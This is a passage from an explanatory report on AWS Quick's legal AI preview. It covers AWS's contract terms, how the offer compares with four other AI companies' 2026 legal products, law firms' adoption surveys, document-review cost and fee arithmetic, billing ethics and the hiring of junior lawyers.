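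| Defence if someone claims that AI output infringes their intellectual property | Yes, with exceptions | No |
| Notice before AWS withdraws an important function | Usually at least 12 months | None |
| Use with sensitive data | Allowed, but the customer must set up security properly | Not advised, unless AWS has said otherwise |

The limits on what AWS would pay are low for legal work. At the prices given earlier, a firm with five lawyers on the Professional plan pays $4,200 a year, and one with 200 pays $51,000, before any extra agent hours. Handing an opponent one privileged memo could do many times that much harm. For the preview, the limit might be zero because AWS doesn't charge separately for the legal tools, though a court might count part of the Quick subscription. AWS also excludes indirect losses and lost profits, revenue and customers, which would be much of the damage if a client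 left.

The agreement protects AWS more than the customer in one important respect. If an outsider sues AWS over a firm's use of Quick, the firm has to cover AWS's losses, and the usual limit doesn't apply. In return, AWS defends customers without a limit when someone claims that Quick's output infringes a copyright or similar right. That defense would not help a firm whose agent missed a deadline or misread a clause.

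AWS's advice on sensitive data is a serious obstacle to using the preview for its advertised purpose, because almost any collection of documents that needs a privilege assessment is sensitive. Unless AWS has told customers that the legal preview is an exception, a firm that used it on a live case would go against AWS's written terms, and a client's lawyer would surely raise that in a negligence claim. The same applies to testing the preview on a closed case, so a firm should get AWS's written agreement first.

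AWS generally lets customers publish benchmarks of its services if they include enough detail for others to repeat them. But it treats observations from testing a preview as its own confidential information, which customers may use only for internal evaluation. This could keep independent accuracy figures scarce until the preview ends. A firm that wants to show a client or judge how carefully it tested Quick should ask AWS for permission in advance.

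These are standard terms, and a large customer may have negotiated better ones. AWS also changes them often. The Service Terms described here date from May 2026, and ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes in companies' terms, recorded two versions within four days in August. The August list of products whose output AWS will defend still included Quick, but only its generally available features.

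AWS makes no promises about outside companies' content, which can come with separate terms. If Vincent gave the hotel group's lawyer a wrong answer, the firm would have to rely on its contract with Clio. Responsibility is harder to assign if Vincent's answer was right but Quick's model changed its meaning while writing the memo. Clio could blame AWS, and AWS could point to its disclaimer. The firm would need both Vincent's answer and the finished memo to show where the error arose. It should also ask its malpractice insurer in advance whether the policy covers mistakes made with AI agents.

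## How does the offer compare with those of other AI companies?

AWS was the last of five big AI companies to launch tools for lawyers in 2026. In October, Ambrogi wrote that the first four had followed essentially the same model. Each supplied legal skills or agents, connected them to the specialist products lawyers already use, and promised that lawyers could get more done in one place. AWS has now done the same. The companies differ mainly in how much they have built for law themselves and in which program they expect lawyers to use.

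### The launches of 2026

Anthropic went first, with a legal plugin in early February for Claude Cowork, a program for delegating tasks to an agent. Shares in Thomson Reuters and other legal publishers fell sharply, and Legal IT Insider ran the headline *Anthropic unveils Claude legal plugin and causes market meltdown*. Few lawyers could have tried the plugin by then, so the fall is evidence only of what investors feared.

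In May, Anthropic expanded its offer for lawyers into Claude for Legal, with more than 20 connectors and 12 plugins for different areas of practice, according to Legal Tech Monitor. ABA Journal's *Anthropic launches Claude for Legal, expands generative AI offerings for lawyers* lists commercial, corporate and employment law among these areas, and also mentions tools for law students and legal clinics. Anthropic also linked Claude to services for people who can't afford a lawyer, such as Courtroom5, which guides people who represent themselves.

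Google announced Gemini Enterprise for Legal on 25 August. *Introducing Gemini Enterprise for Legal* (Kurian, 2026) presented it as part of a suite of industry products, much as AWS later presented its catalog. The suite's first two products were for law and financial services, according to ITWeb's *Google takes Gemini AI into finance, legal sectors* (2026).

OpenAI launched Astra for Law on 17 September. Riley (2026) explains in *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research* that it is not a new model. OpenAI added a legal search index and instructions for legal analysis to its general model, GPT-6 Astra. Microsoft's Copilot for Legal followed on 15 October with more than 20 legal skills. On 28 October, Anthropic added more connectors and a set of legal "artifacts", which are documents or small programs that Claude creates alongside a conversation, according to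 *Introducing artifacts for legal work with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026). AWS made its announcement a month later.

Other companies are in the market too. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, launched Computer for Counsel in June, and the data company Palantir is working with the law firm Kirkland & Ellis.

### The five offers side by side

| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Microsoft | AWS |
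|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Claude for Legal | Gemini Enterprise for Legal | Astra for Law | Copilot for Legal | Legal section of the AWS Quick catalog |
| Specific to law | 12 plugins for areas of practice | Legal agents and skills | Legal search index and instructions | More than 20 skills | A contract plugin, plus agents and skills (number unknown) |
| Where the lawyer works | Claude and Microsoft's office programs | Gemini Enterprise | ChatGPT and Codex | Word and Microsoft's Cowork | Quick, and Word for contracts |
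| Partners | More than 20 connectors, including iManage and NetDocuments | Include iManage, Thomson Reuters and Everlaw | 26 plugins, including Clio, iManage and Relativity | More than two dozen, including Docusign, Harvey and iManage | At least nine, including Clio, Epiq and Thomson Reuters |
| Price | No separate price known | Not disclosed at launch | No price at launch for software developers | Requires Microsoft Copilot | Any Quick plan, with no separate legal price |
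| Availability | Released in May | Preview at launch in August | Selected firms in September; all ChatGPT Enterprise customers can request access since November | General release in October | Preview since November |
| Published test results | For models, not the legal product | For models, not the legal product | 54% of 200 research questions; 20.8% of longer assignments | Microsoft's own scores for edits | None |

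The entries on Google's price and availability come from TechRadar's *Google unveils Gemini AI plans specifically for legal and finance workers*. OpenAI announced in *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026) that it widened access on 17 November.

The prices are hard to compare, because in all five cases a firm may also have to pay for the partners' products.

Models from Anthropic and Google did well on the independent tests described earlier, but the tests didn't measure Claude for Legal or Gemini Enterprise for Legal as a lawyer would use them.

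OpenAI's result is the most useful for judging whether building specifically for law helps. Riley reports that Astra for Law passed 54% of 200 questions from Vals AI's research benchmark, while GPT-6 Astra with ordinary web search passed 38.7%. Both used the same underlying model at its highest setting, so the legal index and instructions probably account for the difference of about 15 percentage points. However, OpenAI chose the benchmark, and the index covers only US law.

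A connector to a good legal source might help Quick as much, but AWS has not published a comparison of Quick with and without its legal connectors.

### Word, a legal index and a cloud

Microsoft's advantage is that lawyers already write in Word, so they don't have to open a new program or persuade their firm to buy from a new supplier. When Copilot reviews a contract, it works out how a clause should change, and Word makes the edit as an ordinary tracked change and keeps the formatting. Copilot can also draft from approved precedents that a firm keeps in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store.

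The other companies have followed Microsoft in offering AI tools inside Word. OpenAI made ChatGPT for Word generally available on the day it launched Astra for Law, and Anthropic has integrated Claude with Microsoft's programs. AiSeek's *AWS Quick adds a browser workspace, updated extension and Microsoft 365 add-ins* (2026) reports that AWS has updated its Quick add-ins for Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook. Microsoft still controls how Word develops and what add-ins can do there.

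OpenAI has put more work into legal research. Its index covers court decisions, statutes, regulations and other US legal material at more than 230 million web addresses. The court decisions come from CourtListener, a database run by the nonprofit Free Law Project. The index would be valuable for a lawsuit in Ohio, but much less so for one in London.

OpenAI's engineers have also worked inside individual law firms. At Sullivan & Cromwell, they helped build a tool that compares a new agreement with the firm's negotiating playbooks and selected precedents, then proposes changes. Latham & Watkins is helping OpenAI design controls for ethical walls and clients' instructions. AWS, by contrast, has said it expects firms and partners to add much of the legal know-how to Quick.

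AWS's main advantage is its cloud. AFP's *Amazon Banks on Trust to Drive Business Adoption of AI Agents* (2026) calls AWS the world's leading cloud provider, although Microsoft and Google are closing the gap. Russell Jukes, a senior technology executive at DXC Technology, which uses Quick, told Millward that many vendors are competing to supply an AI "overlay" for other software. He said Amazon is different because "they've got the layers underneath it."

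Quick could be easier to adopt for a company that already keeps its data with AWS, because the company has an account and a contract with AWS and its security staff know the service. Quick can link a spreadsheet directly to AWS's databases and file storage. Some legal vendors also sell through AWS's online marketplace. Robinson notes that Epiq sells its Discover platform there.

But Quick still needs a connector and the right permissions to read a firm's documents, even if they are already stored on AWS. The advantage is also mostly over Anthropic and OpenAI, since Microsoft and Google have large clouds of their own.

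### AWS also sells its competitors' models

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and AWS sells Anthropic's Claude models through Bedrock. On 2 December, two days after the legal launch, Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced that customers could run Claude in their own data centres on equipment that AWS installs and operates. Amazon says requests and answers stay within the customer's security perimeter, and that neither AWS nor Anthropic trains on them. Amazon has not said that Quick can run this way, so a law firm that wanted this would probably have to build or buy its own tool.

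AWS also sells OpenAI's models. Mitchell (2026) wrote in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra for paid ChatGPT users* that GPT-6 Astra would be available to developers through both OpenAI and AWS.

AWS can therefore earn money from legal AI even if few lawyers use Quick. It gets paid for the computing if a firm builds its own contract tool with Claude on Bedrock or buys software from a vendor that runs its models on AWS. AWS gains less if the firm subscribes to Claude for Legal directly or moves its work to Microsoft.

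AWS may have built so little for lawyers itself partly because some of its cloud customers sell legal software, and a full legal product could take business from them. Connectors let AWS offer lawyers something while leaving most of the specialist work to the vendors. But AWS hasn't given this as its reason.

### Legal software companies on every platform

Many legal vendors appear in several of the five offers. Thomson Reuters takes part in all five, and Harvey, Legora and NetDocuments in at least four. *Several items re: Anthropic’s recent announcement*, a blog post that quotes Artificial Lawyer, says that Harvey, Legora, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis all had some role in Claude for Legal.

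The vendors seem eager to join. When OpenAI launched Astra for Law with 26 plugins, it named only four of the companies behind them. Other vendors soon emailed journalists about theirs, and by the next day *Yesterday Came OpenAI's Launch Into Legal* (Ambrogi, 2026) had listed 12 plugins. One was Clio's Vincent, which lawyers can use in OpenAI's Codex as well as in Quick.

The products a partner makes available may differ from one AI company to another. Thomson Reuters is bringing information about a firm's cases into ChatGPT from HighQ, its document and collaboration platform, and has previewed a connector for CoCounsel, its AI legal assistant. Microsoft's list of partners includes HighQ but not CoCounsel. AWS names Thomson Reuters but doesn't say which Thomson Reuters products a lawyer can reach from Quick, so a firm should check before counting on legal research there.

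Many large law firms keep their files in iManage, which has links to the other four companies' products but isn't among the nine legal and contract companies that Robinson names in AWS's catalog. These firms would need to ask AWS whether a connector exists. According to Anthropic's *Claude per il settore legale*, Claude's iManage connector follows the firm's access permissions and leaves an auditable record.

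### Why a vendor would join, and what it risks

A vendor that doesn't link its service to AI companies' assistants could lose customers to one that does. If the hotel group's lawyer works in Quick all day and can ask Vincent a legal question through it, the lawyer may see little reason to open a different research service. The link can also be fairly cheap to build, since one Model Context Protocol server can work with several companies' assistants.

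Vendors that build their own assistants also benefit from better models. Harvey uses GPT-6 Astra for drafting. In OpenAI's *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Harvey's president, Gabe Pereyra, credits the model with handling more context and producing better-structured documents. OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) says that Harvey and Legora will be able to build on the legal version too.

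The main risk for the vendor is losing its direct relationship with the lawyer. Suppose Vincent finds the cases on late deliveries and Quick writes them into a memo. The lawyer works in Quick and may hardly notice Clio's part. When Clio's subscription comes up for renewal, the firm might ask for a lower price, or AWS might have a cheaper research partner.

Several vendors are trying to avoid this by becoming the main workspace themselves. LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters and Harvey all announced platforms in August that coordinate agents and connect to a firm's own knowledge, according to Law360 Pulse's *Legal AI Shifts From Attys Prompting To AI Handling Work*. LexisNexis owns Law360. Sean Fitzpatrick, who runs LexisNexis's legal business, said legal professionals shouldn't have to spend their time "switching among tools". AWS makes almost the same argument for Quick, so Quick and LexisNexis's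 platform are competing to be the one place where a lawyer does all their work.

Thomson Reuters has launched its own AI model, Thomson 1.0, which it trained on its legal research content. The model uses open-source technology, according to *OpenAI launches legal-focused AI platform, escalating race for law firm users* (2026) by Reuters, which Thomson Reuters owns. The model could make the company less dependent on OpenAI and Anthropic, although it still connects its products to theirs.

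The risk varies by vendor. Thomson Reuters and Clio have collections of legal material that an AI company can't easily reproduce, and NetDocuments holds the client files that an agent needs. Harvey and Legora are probably more exposed, because their main product is an AI assistant, which the five large companies also sell. Harvey and Legora also buy models from companies that now compete with them for law firms.

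Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how fast those models are improving. On an OpenAI test of professional work, some of it legal, GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3%, compared with 53.6% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Such improvements benefit both Harvey's product and ChatGPT, so to keep its customers, Harvey has to offer something more, such as the feature in its August release that remembers how individual lawyers work.

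Harvey and Legora also have to stand out from each other. In October they launched the same kind of product under the same name a day apart, according to LawFuel's *Harvey and Legora Launch the Same Product, Under the Same Name* (2026).

Harvey raised $200 million in March at a valuation of $11 billion, and Legora reached a valuation of $5.6 billion the same month, according to YesPress' *AI Legal Tech Players Compared* (2026). Anthropic's February plugin had already alarmed the stock market, so investors evidently thought the two could withstand some competition from AI companies. But the valuations predate Claude for Legal's expansion in May and the four launches that followed, so they aren't evidence of what investors think of the vendors' prospects now.

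Joel Hron, Thomson Reuters's chief technology officer, made the vendors' case when OpenAI launched its legal product. "The value is not in connectivity alone," he said, because lawyers also need trustworthy legal knowledge, the background to a case and proper controls. Thomson Reuters sells all of these, so it has an interest in making this argument. OpenAI's test still supports the argument somewhat, because a legal index and legal instructions made a general model noticeably better at research.

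### Did AWS come too late?

Anthropic had a legal plugin almost ten months before AWS, and Microsoft's tools are already in general release. AWS has no legal database and has published no test results. In July, Artificial Lawyer saw no sign that Amazon wanted to move into law in a major way, and thought the company would have to hire experienced lawyers to offer something of real value.

AWS's competitors had already hired specialists. Practice Source's *OpenAI launches legal vertical with hire of Ironclad co-founder* reports that OpenAI recruited Jason Boehmig, a co-founder of the contract software company Ironclad, which had built its AI contract review on OpenAI's models. Microsoft built its Legal Agent with the former team of Robin AI, a contract review company. AWS hasn't announced a comparable hire.

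AWS also lacks law firms that will vouch for its product. Google launched with Cleary, Freshfields, Weil and Williams & Connolly, according to TIC's en la Web's *Google quiere ser el abogado de tu abogado* (2026). OpenAI and Microsoft have named firms too. But an endorsement doesn't mean a firm has chosen only one supplier. The blog post that quotes Artificial Lawyer described Freshfields as fully committed to Claude in May, three months before the firm appeared as a launch customer for Google.

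AWS argues that a workspace for the whole company is worth more than a tool for one profession. Thakkar says that companies have added AI to office programs designed decades ago, so employees have to switch between applications and never get the full benefit. Agents in Quick can draw on email, chats, databases and business software in one place.

This argument is strongest for a company's own legal department. In the dispute with the laundry, the hotel group's lawyer needs delivery records from the hotels, invoices from finance and emails from the purchasing manager. If all those departments use Quick, the lawyer can ask for the evidence without first explaining the case to each of them. An outside law firm gains less, because most of its evidence comes from clients and opponents, and its own knowledge is largely in its document store.

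AFP reports that AWS is also betting on stronger safeguards and lower prices to persuade businesses to use AI agents. The safeguards don't yet set AWS apart for lawyers, because it hasn't fully documented the ones it promises for legal work. OpenAI offers eligible firms zero data retention through its developer service, and Google advertises governance controls as part of its legal product.

William Blair, an investment bank, wrote that companies may be slow to replace Microsoft's and Google's office programs with products like Quick Docs because the existing programs are so well established, though it also saw the release as a sign of AWS's ambition. Millward reports that AWS's spreadsheet and presentation programs won't enter preview until January. AWS and HP also plan to offer Quick on some HP computers next year, which could introduce it to people who would never have looked for it.

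Lawyers may be particularly slow to change. Even if the hotel group's legal department liked Quick Docs, the laundry's lawyer would probably still send contracts in Word. But the legal tools don't depend on Quick Docs succeeding, because AWS's contract plugin works in Word.

AWS's late start may also matter less if firms use several AI products at once. In a Morgan Stanley survey that Millward cites, 60% of companies had added an AI model for coding while keeping the ones they had. Law firms may be less willing to do this, since every additional product that handles client files needs its own security review. After Google's launch, the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web wrote that, in its experience, the market is just as fragmented six months after a big company releases a new industry product, and there are more contracts to sign.

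For now, a law firm that already pays for Copilot and keeps its documents in iManage has little reason to add Quick. But if a company's other departments use Quick every day, its lawyers can try the legal tools at little extra cost and judge whether sharing a workspace with their colleagues makes up for having fewer tools made for law.

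## What do such tools change in lawyers' work and fees?

The launch coverage, from Li's article on the first day to Millward's on 4 December, includes no law firm's results with the new AWS agents, and no firm seems to have published any since. AWS says Quick can help legal teams with their contracts by "turning hours of review into minutes", but gives no figures to support this. The evidence on AI's effect on legal work comes from other tools, and much of it is from surveys, several of them by companies that sell legal AI.

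### Who uses legal AI, and for what

The International Legal Technology Association (ILTA) surveys its member firms every year. In 2026, more than 500 firms with 140,000 lawyers in a dozen countries took part, according to *Which AI Product Is Most Popular Among Law Firms?* (Ambrogi, 2026). Of these firms, 94% were "using or exploring" generative AI, up from 80% a year earlier. ILTA also asked which products they were using or exploring.

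| Product | All firms | Under 50 lawyers | 700 or more lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 76% | 59% | 88% |
| Claude | 44% | 42% | 64% |
| CoCounsel | 44% | 40% | 43% |
| Harvey | 43% | 22% | 84% |
| Legora | 16% | 6% | 47% |

The most common product is, like Amazon Quick, a general assistant, so firms evidently don't insist on tools made only for lawyers. But it also means most firms already have one. Ambrogi's article doesn't mention Quick, which firms could already buy.

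Firms most commonly used AI for first drafts, meeting notes, legal research, and summarising or analysing long documents, with between 73% and 79% using it for each. AWS offers help with all of these tasks.

The phrase "using or exploring" includes both a firm where two partners are trying out Harvey and one where every lawyer uses it daily. Firms that join a technology association are also probably keener on AI than the average firm.

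The figure is much lower when firms are asked about full implementation. In a November report from Best Law Firms, which ranks US firms, 28% of firms with 20 or more lawyers said they had fully implemented generative AI across several practice areas, up from 11% a year earlier (Blake, 2026, *Full Generative AI Rollout More Than Doubles at US Law Firms*). Among firms with at least 150 lawyers, the share rose from 23% to 56%.

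Company legal departments may be further ahead. The *In-House Innovation Report* (2026) from Everlaw, which sells document review software, found that 86% of 300 in-house legal professionals in the US were on teams that used generative AI for legal work, up from 52% in 2025. Only 37% were on teams that used it extensively, while 49% were on teams that used it for selected tasks.

### Having a licence and using it

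Individual lawyers decide how much to use the AI tools their firms license. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the National Association for Law Placement (NALP), which studies legal hiring, and its sister foundation asked 1,302 US law graduates from the class of 2022 about their use of AI at work. *A significant percentage of US law school grads rarely uses AI* (So, 2026) reports that 48% used it "frequently" or "occasionally". Another 30% had access but rarely used it, and 22% never used it.

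In a parallel survey of 409 graduates in Canada, 54% used the tools regularly (Mach, 2026, *New survey finds just over half of lawyers who graduated in 2022*). As in the other survey, 30% had tools they rarely used. Both surveys are almost a year old and predate all five of the big AI companies' legal launches, so use has probably grown. They still show why a firm shouldn't judge the success of Quick by the number of accounts it has bought.

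The law firm Clyde & Co has reported much higher use. Its chief information officer, Matt Simpkin, said in October that adoption of Microsoft's Copilot was approaching 90%, after a year of building it into lawyers' daily work. The firm has decided to give every colleague a premium licence. Ambrogi took the figure from Microsoft's launch announcement and does not define adoption. It could mean that nearly 90% of staff use Copilot every day, or that they have opened it at least once.

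Few firms seem able to measure how AI tools change their work. LawFuel's *Law Firms Are Rolling Out AI Faster Than They Can Measure Changes* (2026) carries a press release from BARBRI, a legal training company, which found that firms were buying tools faster than they were training people or measuring returns. BARBRI has an interest in this finding because it sells training, but the finding is consistent with the NALP surveys. A firm trying Quick could count how many lawyers used it for client work in the past week, and compare the hours they spent on similar tasks before and after they started using it.

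Even regular use may not save much time. Artificial Lawyer's *AI Gains Slim for Most Staff, Is Legal Different?* (2026) reports on a Deloitte survey of 25,000 UK employees in all kinds of work, most of whom used AI but saw only very small gains. Aneesh Mehta, a lawyer at Microsoft, said Copilot can often cut a first contract review from an hour to several minutes, but the students in the Vincent trial saved much less time than that.

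### What a large document review would cost

The tool could save far more time on document review than on most legal tasks, because lawyers may not have to read most of the documents. In the earlier example of 100,000 documents, reading everything would take 2,000 hours, assuming a reviewer reads 50 documents an hour. Reading only the 6,250 documents the tool flagged and a sample of 1,500 others would take 155 hours.

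That saves 92%, but the two reviews aren't equally thorough, because the lawyers would never see most of the privileged documents the tool missed. People who read every document would miss some too.

The saving also depends on how many false alarms the tool raises. In the example, 76% of the flagged documents are privileged. If the figure were 30%, close to the precision of the AI in the Redgrave study, the tool would have to flag about 15,800 documents to find the same 4,750 privileged ones, and the lawyers would need about 347 hours.

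Somebody also has to set up the review, which took Arnold & Porter nearly two weeks. Adding 80 hours for setup raises the total in the example from 155 hours to 235. The firm's estimated saving of 75% may be a better guide than 92% because it comes from a real case.

Software is harder to price. If an agent in Quick spent 30 seconds on each document, the review would use about 833 agent hours and cost $2,500 at AWS's rate for extra hours, but the real time is unknown. If a partner's system did the work and charged by the document, every 10 cents per document would add $10,000. *Clients pressure firm and in-house lawyers to adopt legal AI* (Carolino, 2026) reports that lawyers surveyed by DISCO, another legal software company, were also unsure how to predict what legal AI would cost.

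### Who gains from the saving

Who gets the money depends on how the firm charges. Suppose, using invented figures, that it bills $100 for each hour of review, pays its reviewers $60 an hour and spends $10,000 on software. To keep the arithmetic simple, everyone has the same rate, although the attorney who sets up the review would cost more.

| Review and fee | Client pays | Firm spends | Firm keeps |
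|---|---|---|---|
| People read everything, hourly fee | $200,000 | $120,000 | $80,000 |
| AI review, hourly fee plus software at cost | $33,500 | $24,100 | $9,400 |
| AI review, fixed fee of $200,000 | $200,000 | $24,100 | $175,900 |
| AI review, fixed fee of $100,000 | $100,000 | $24,100 | $75,900 |

Under hourly billing, the client saves $166,500 and the firm keeps $70,600 less. The firm can make up the difference only if it finds other paying work for all 1,765 hours its reviewers no longer spend on this case. A firm without that much work has a financial reason to avoid the tool, or to use it but have people read more documents than necessary.

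Under a fixed fee, the firm benefits from every hour it saves until the client negotiates a lower price. At a price of about $104,000, the firm would keep as much as it did when people read everything, and the client would pay roughly half as much as before. Clients who know what the tools can do are more likely to ask for such a price, and in-house lawyers increasingly use the tools. The hotel group could also run the review in its own legal department and pay an outside firm only for the difficult documents.

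### What lawyers may charge for

Under the ABA's Formal Opinion 512, a lawyer who bills by the hour may charge only for time actually worked. A lawyer who spends 15 minutes giving a tool the information it needs to draft a pleading may bill those 15 minutes and the time spent reviewing the draft, but not the hours the draft would once have taken. In the example, the firm could bill 235 hours rather than 2,000.

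The ABA also says that if an AI tool makes the work much faster, charging the same fixed fee as without it may be unreasonable. That puts the $200,000 fixed fee in doubt, but the ABA doesn't say how much of the saving lawyers must pass on to the client. The Virginia State Bar is more permissive. In Legal Ethics Opinion 1901, it reasons that a fixed fee can also reflect the lawyer's skill and the value of the result, so the fee doesn't become unreasonable just because the work took less time.

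The ABA distinguishes between software costs that are overhead and those that are expenses for a particular client. A firm should normally absorb the cost of a tool built into its everyday software. If it pays for a tool per use on a client's case, it can charge the client the actual cost, provided the client agreed beforehand. A Quick subscription looks like overhead, while extra agent hours spent on the hotel group's lawsuit look more like an expense. The firm would need records showing which client each agent hour was for.

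A firm generally bears the expense of learning to use the tool, unless the client asked for that tool. It could charge the client for the two weeks of setup, because identifying the lawyers in a particular dispute is work for that client.

### Hiring of junior lawyers and paralegals

The hours that disappear in the example belong mostly to junior lawyers, paralegals and contract attorneys. If AI were already replacing much of their work, firms might hire fewer of them. In 2025, US firms with more than 500 lawyers hired about 540 fewer new graduates than the year before, a fall of 7.5% and the first since 2014, according to NALP figures reported by the legal news site Above the Law. Law firms of all sizes hired about 940 fewer, though from a smaller graduating class, according to the Law School Admission Council (LSAC).

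The timing makes AI an unlikely main cause. Large firms usually recruit graduates from their summer programmes, so most of those who started in 2025 had been summer associates in 2024. They had received their offers in 2023, when firms had barely begun to use generative AI. NALP (2025) warned in its September bulletin that large firms would probably hire fewer graduates because many had cut their summer programmes.

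Hiring at large firms may fall again. The average summer class shrank from ten students per office in 2023 to nine in 2024 and eight in 2025, according to NALP's recruiting report (2026). The 2025 class graduated in 2026. Firms knew more about AI when they chose this class than when they chose earlier ones, so AI could have had more influence on their decisions, but the figures don't include the firms' reasons.

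Other reports on legal employment are more encouraging. *Jobs & JDs Employment for the Class of 2025* (Gray and Taylor, 2026) describes the class as having done exceptionally well overall despite the upheaval around it. US legal sector employment rose by 2,400 jobs in October 2026 to a record high, according to Law360's *US Legal Sector Jobs Reached Record High In October*.

Firms are also hiring experienced lawyers. In 2025, 141 US and Canadian firms hired 3,296 lawyers from other employers and 3,039 new associates, according to the legal information site FindLaw. AI might encourage this if firms now need people who can check drafts more than people who can write them. But firms also hire experienced lawyers to gain their clients or their knowledge of a busy area of law.

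The monthly job figures combine paralegals with lawyers and everyone else in the sector, so growth elsewhere could hide a fall in paralegal jobs. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected in 2025 that the number of paralegals would hardly change between 2024 and 2034, but this forecast doesn't measure how many paralegals firms have hired since.

None of these figures isolates the effect of AI, because interest rates, the number of corporate deals and the size of the graduating class also affect hiring. A better test would be to compare similar firms that adopted the same tools at different times and check whether their hiring of juniors diverged.

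### Does routine work train young lawyers?

Reading several thousand emails for privilege teaches a lawyer to recognize recurring problems, such as managers who copy in a lawyer for no legal reason. This helps the lawyer later judge whether an AI tool has labeled an email correctly. If the tool reads the emails instead, the firm saves money now but may have fewer people able to check the tool in ten years. Firms that hire experienced lawyers from elsewhere instead of graduates still depend on other firms to train them.

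In *Scaling up*, a 2026 survey of 543 UK legal professionals by LexisNexis, which sells legal AI, 52% were concerned about becoming too reliant on AI.

But much of this routine work is poor training. A junior lawyer probably learns more from the first 50 hours of a document review than from the next 500, and a firm can still give juniors those 50 hours. It could have them label a few hundred documents before they see the tool's answers, then discuss the differences with a senior lawyer. This would also help the firm check the tool. However, a client who knows that the tool can do a first pass may refuse to pay for a junior to do the same.

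Young lawyers also have to learn to use AI itself. In the Canadian survey, 97% had not used AI tools during their studies, mainly because there were few to use. In *Can law schools learn from computer science programs*, Main (2026) argues that graduates will encounter AI as soon as they start work and will lack the judgment to use it well without training.

### Would cheaper work create more of it?

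Lower prices could also increase the demand for lawyers. The hotel group may have hundreds of small supplier contracts that no lawyer has read because a review would cost more than the likely loss. If the price fell by four-fifths, the group might have all of them checked. Many people also need a lawyer but can't afford one. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the US, found in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or not enough with 92% of their serious civil legal problems.

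But lawyers' total hours would fall unless demand grew a lot. In the document review example, each review takes 235 hours instead of 2,000, so clients would have to order more than eight times as many reviews to keep the same number of people busy. That seems unlikely for large lawsuits, since cheaper document review wouldn't lead companies to sue each other more. Such growth is more plausible for contracts and everyday advice, but some of those clients will ask an AI tool instead of a lawyer.

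AI may also create legal work by making it easier for people to bring claims themselves. A senior lawyer at a large firm told LexisNexis of a "huge increase in litigation" by claimants who use AI, some of it without merit. In the same survey, 77% of respondents said that AI was causing clients or the public to misinterpret the law. Answering more claims and correcting more misunderstandings would raise lawyers' income, but it would also raise defendants' costs. The record number of legal jobs in October is consistent with growing demand, but it doesn't show how much of it comes from AI.
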